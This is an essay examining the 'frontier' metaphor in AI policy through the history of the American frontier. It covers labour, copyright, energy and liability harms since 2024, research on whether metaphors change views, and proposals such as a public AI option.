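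The title of their essay fits poorly with the history of "frontier AI". Since 2023, companies and governments have mostly used that phrase for models that need extra oversight. Wakefield, a geographer, complains that AI safety advocates have turned the frontier from an open edge into a fence. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argues for rejecting the term altogether.

### What historians now say about the American frontier

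In *The Significance of the Frontier in American History*, an 1893 lecture, the historian Frederick Jackson Turner argued that free land in the West explained how America had developed. In his account, settlers who could get land could support themselves, and economic independence brought political power. Frontier life, he thought, also made people inventive, individualist and hostile to control. He wrote that frontier democracy had "its dangers as well as its benefits".

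Only the settlers saw the land as free. Turner called the frontier "the meeting point between savagery and civilization", but Nobles (1992), in *Frederick Jackson Turner*, points out that the people already living there had territories, trade networks and stable societies. For them, the settlers' advance brought "displacement, destruction, and death". From the 1980s, Patricia Nelson Limerick and other "New Western Historians" made these losses central to their accounts of the frontier, and Sanders and Schneier rely on their work.

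Other research undermines Turner's explanation of the American character. According to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Myth of the American Frontier Got Its Start* (2023), Turner himself lost faith in it after finding that settlers from New England, Appalachia and the plantation South kept their own customs even when they moved to similar country. Brinkley's *The Unfinished Nation* quotes a historian who thought the westerner "fundamentally imitator rather than innovator". Turner's claim that the frontier had closed by 1890 is also doubtful. Athenaeum Review (2019) notes that settlers received title to more homesteads between 1900 and 1920 than in the previous forty years.

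This history supports the second step of Sanders and Schneier's argument more than the fourth. The army had already defeated most Native American resistance by the time Turner spoke, so his theory can't have been the excuse for taking the West. Older beliefs about America's destiny did serve that purpose, though, and Theodore Roosevelt later used frontier history to defend conquest overseas.

Advocates of open exploration can't rely on Turner either. If he was right that the frontier promoted democracy, it did so because ordinary people could own land. A chatbot subscriber doesn't own the model, and the company can raise the price or withdraw the service. Having a model that you can download and run yourself is closer to owning land. The White House plan supports such models, and Wakefield fears that AI will otherwise become "a closed corporate service". But attackers can download them too,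 and a dangerous model can't be recalled once it is released.

### The costs since 2024

For labour, Sanders and Schneier give the example of Kenyan workers who earned little more than a dollar an hour labelling text for OpenAI, including descriptions of murder and child abuse. The labels helped train a filter that keeps such material away from ChatGPT's users, who benefit from work that exposed the labellers to it. By 2025 AI companies were also paying doctors, lawyers and programmers to produce training material, some at more than $100 an hour, but low-paid labelling continued.

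Unlike people driven off their land, the labellers agreed to the work and received wages, though that matters less if they had few other jobs available. Reducing the harm would also have cost little. Paying fifty full-time workers an extra $10 an hour would cost about $1 million a year, which would not noticeably slow a company that spends billions on computing.

The essay's claim that AI companies had faced no significant penalties for using other people's work is out of date. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. The judge had ruled that training on books could be lawful but that building a library of pirated ones was not. The gold-rush comparison still partly holds, because the company took the books first and paid later. The payment was less than 1% of the company's valuation at the time.

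The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their use to more than double by 2030. The clearest case of rule-breaking comes from Memphis, where Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines for months before it had air-pollution permits. The company maintained that temporary turbines didn't need them. People living nearby breathed the exhaust, including those who didn't use xAI's chatbot. In its plan, the White House promises to reject "radical climate dogma" and tells officials to remove climate change from the government's guidelines on AI risk. This is the sort of permission Sanders and Schneier meant.

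They also expected AI companies to claim the legal immunity that websites have for what their users post. Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* explains why the choice of comparison matters here. The immunity may cover a chatbot if judges treat it as a kind of search engine, but the company could be liable if they treat the chatbot as the author of its answers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. But the White House plan orders a review of consumer-protection cases to remove theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation".

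The harms are real, and some companies have broken rules, but none of this shows that the word "frontier" was responsible. Karpf offers a simpler explanation, that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money". A company that saves millions by skipping a permit has a motive to do so whatever people call its product.

### Where the comparison breaks down

If one family farms 160 acres of land, no other family can, but a million people can use the same program at once. People can find a new proof or drug design without taking it from anyone. Many users also benefit immediately, including people in countries that had no part in building the AI models. John Perry Barlow, a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, made a similar point about the internet: "Unlike previous frontiers, this one has no end."

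AI relies on some resources that are as scarce as land. Two data centres can't use the same electricity, and a town's water supply is limited. Sanders and Schneier also compare training data to water in the West, but copying a novel leaves the author's copy intact, whereas a farmer who diverts a river leaves less for the farms downstream. The author loses sales if the model produces cheap substitutes that readers buy instead. In a 2025 case against Meta, the judge thought this kind of harm could often make training unlawful, but ruled against the writers who sued because they had too little evidence of it.

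Defenders of rapid development can also reply that a word's history doesn't show that a policy is wrong. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which Barlow co-founded, campaigns for privacy and free speech. Saying "most capable AI" instead would not change the labellers' wages or the fumes in Memphis. Sanders and Schneier partly accept this, saying that low pay "can't be equated" with slavery and that none of the harms they describe is inevitable. The history is most useful as a reminder to ask who already lives in the supposedly empty territory.

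Wakefield gives the best defence of keeping the metaphor. She argues that new abilities and art forms emerge at the edges, where nobody yet knows the rules, and that early guardrails can prevent them from ever appearing. She compares AI safety to climate policy, and objects to the Earth scientist Johan Rockström's picture of humanity as a man standing too close to the edge of Victoria Falls. She replies that people travel from around the world to stand there. Her argument is a fair defence of artists and hobbyists who experiment with existing models. It is much weaker for the most dangerous systems, because an accident with one could harm the rest of the world and not only the people who chose to take the risk.

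### Whether metaphors change policy views

The Institute for Law & AI's review covers 55 analogies for AI and describes how they could affect policy, from attracting investors to guiding judges. It says that "frontier" suggests danger, uncertainty and opportunity, and perhaps a wild space with little oversight. In one of its historical examples, the US military called the internet "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea, which helped expand the military's role in cybersecurity. In such cases, it is unclear whether the analogy led to the policy or was chosen to support it, since a military that wanted a larger role had good reason to prefer that word.

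Experiments give clearer evidence of a more modest effect. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors the public uses for AI, cites decades of research showing that metaphors can change behaviour. The institute describes a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured policing more than people who read about it as a "virus", though a majority in both groups favoured policing.

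The most relevant test found an even smaller effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 815 Americans about AI before and after they read several pages of articles. Some articles described AI in human terms, with phrases such as "how they think", and others gave the same facts in neutral language. The wording made little or no difference to people's views on losing control of AI, on jobs or on safety testing. A separate group of 97 people read explicit warnings about AI's dangers, and their views shifted substantially.

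Hou and colleagues tested human-like language rather than the word "frontier", and they measured only the immediate effect of one reading. Years of repetition might have a larger effect. Still, their results suggest that an argument's content matters more than its vocabulary. A single word probably has its largest effect in law, where a definition determines which companies must obey a rule. Judges often give words their ordinary meaning, so a statute that didn't define "frontier AI" could cover different systems from the ones its drafters intended.

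### Advocates of slowing down use the word too

In July 2026 AI company employees called their open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei used the phrase for his two essays. He begins the first by recalling that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, then says that building AI too fast would be "reckless". He evidently expects the frontier to bring great benefits but also risks.

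Leaders tried to control the pace of settlement on the American frontier. Britain's king banned settlement beyond the Appalachians in 1763, George Washington wanted to settle the Northwest one state at a time, and Thomas Jefferson hoped to fill the land in orderly stages. Turner says all such attempts were "in vain", and Wakefield repeats the point with approval. But these failures are weak evidence about AI, because anyone with a wagon could head west and no government could watch every trail, while only a few companies can train the most capable models, and they need huge data centres to do it.

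### A public option and other remedies

Sanders and Schneier propose reforms rather than a halt. The main one is an "AI public option", meaning models under democratic control that anyone could use and build on. They also call for labour standards for data work, more protection against bias and harmful output, minimum rules agreed between countries, and wider sharing of the profits.

Switzerland has built something close to a public option. In September 2025, two of its public universities and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model that anyone can download. Its developers documented the training data and left out websites that had opted out. Apertus shows that a public body can build a useful model while respecting opt-outs, but it was well behind the best commercial models. Matching those would cost a government billions of dollars a year. The White House plans a cheaper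 approach, asking companies to give researchers access to their computing power and models, which leaves the companies in charge.

A public option would give people an alternative to the large companies, but it would not by itself raise labellers' pay, and running another set of models would use more electricity. Those problems need their own remedies, such as wage rules, licence fees for authors and charges for pollution. Most of these remedies are compatible with fast development. Suppose a service costs $100 to provide and does $10 of harm to people who get nothing from it. If the provider has to pay for the harm, the price rises to $110, and only customers who value the service at less than its full cost stop buying it.
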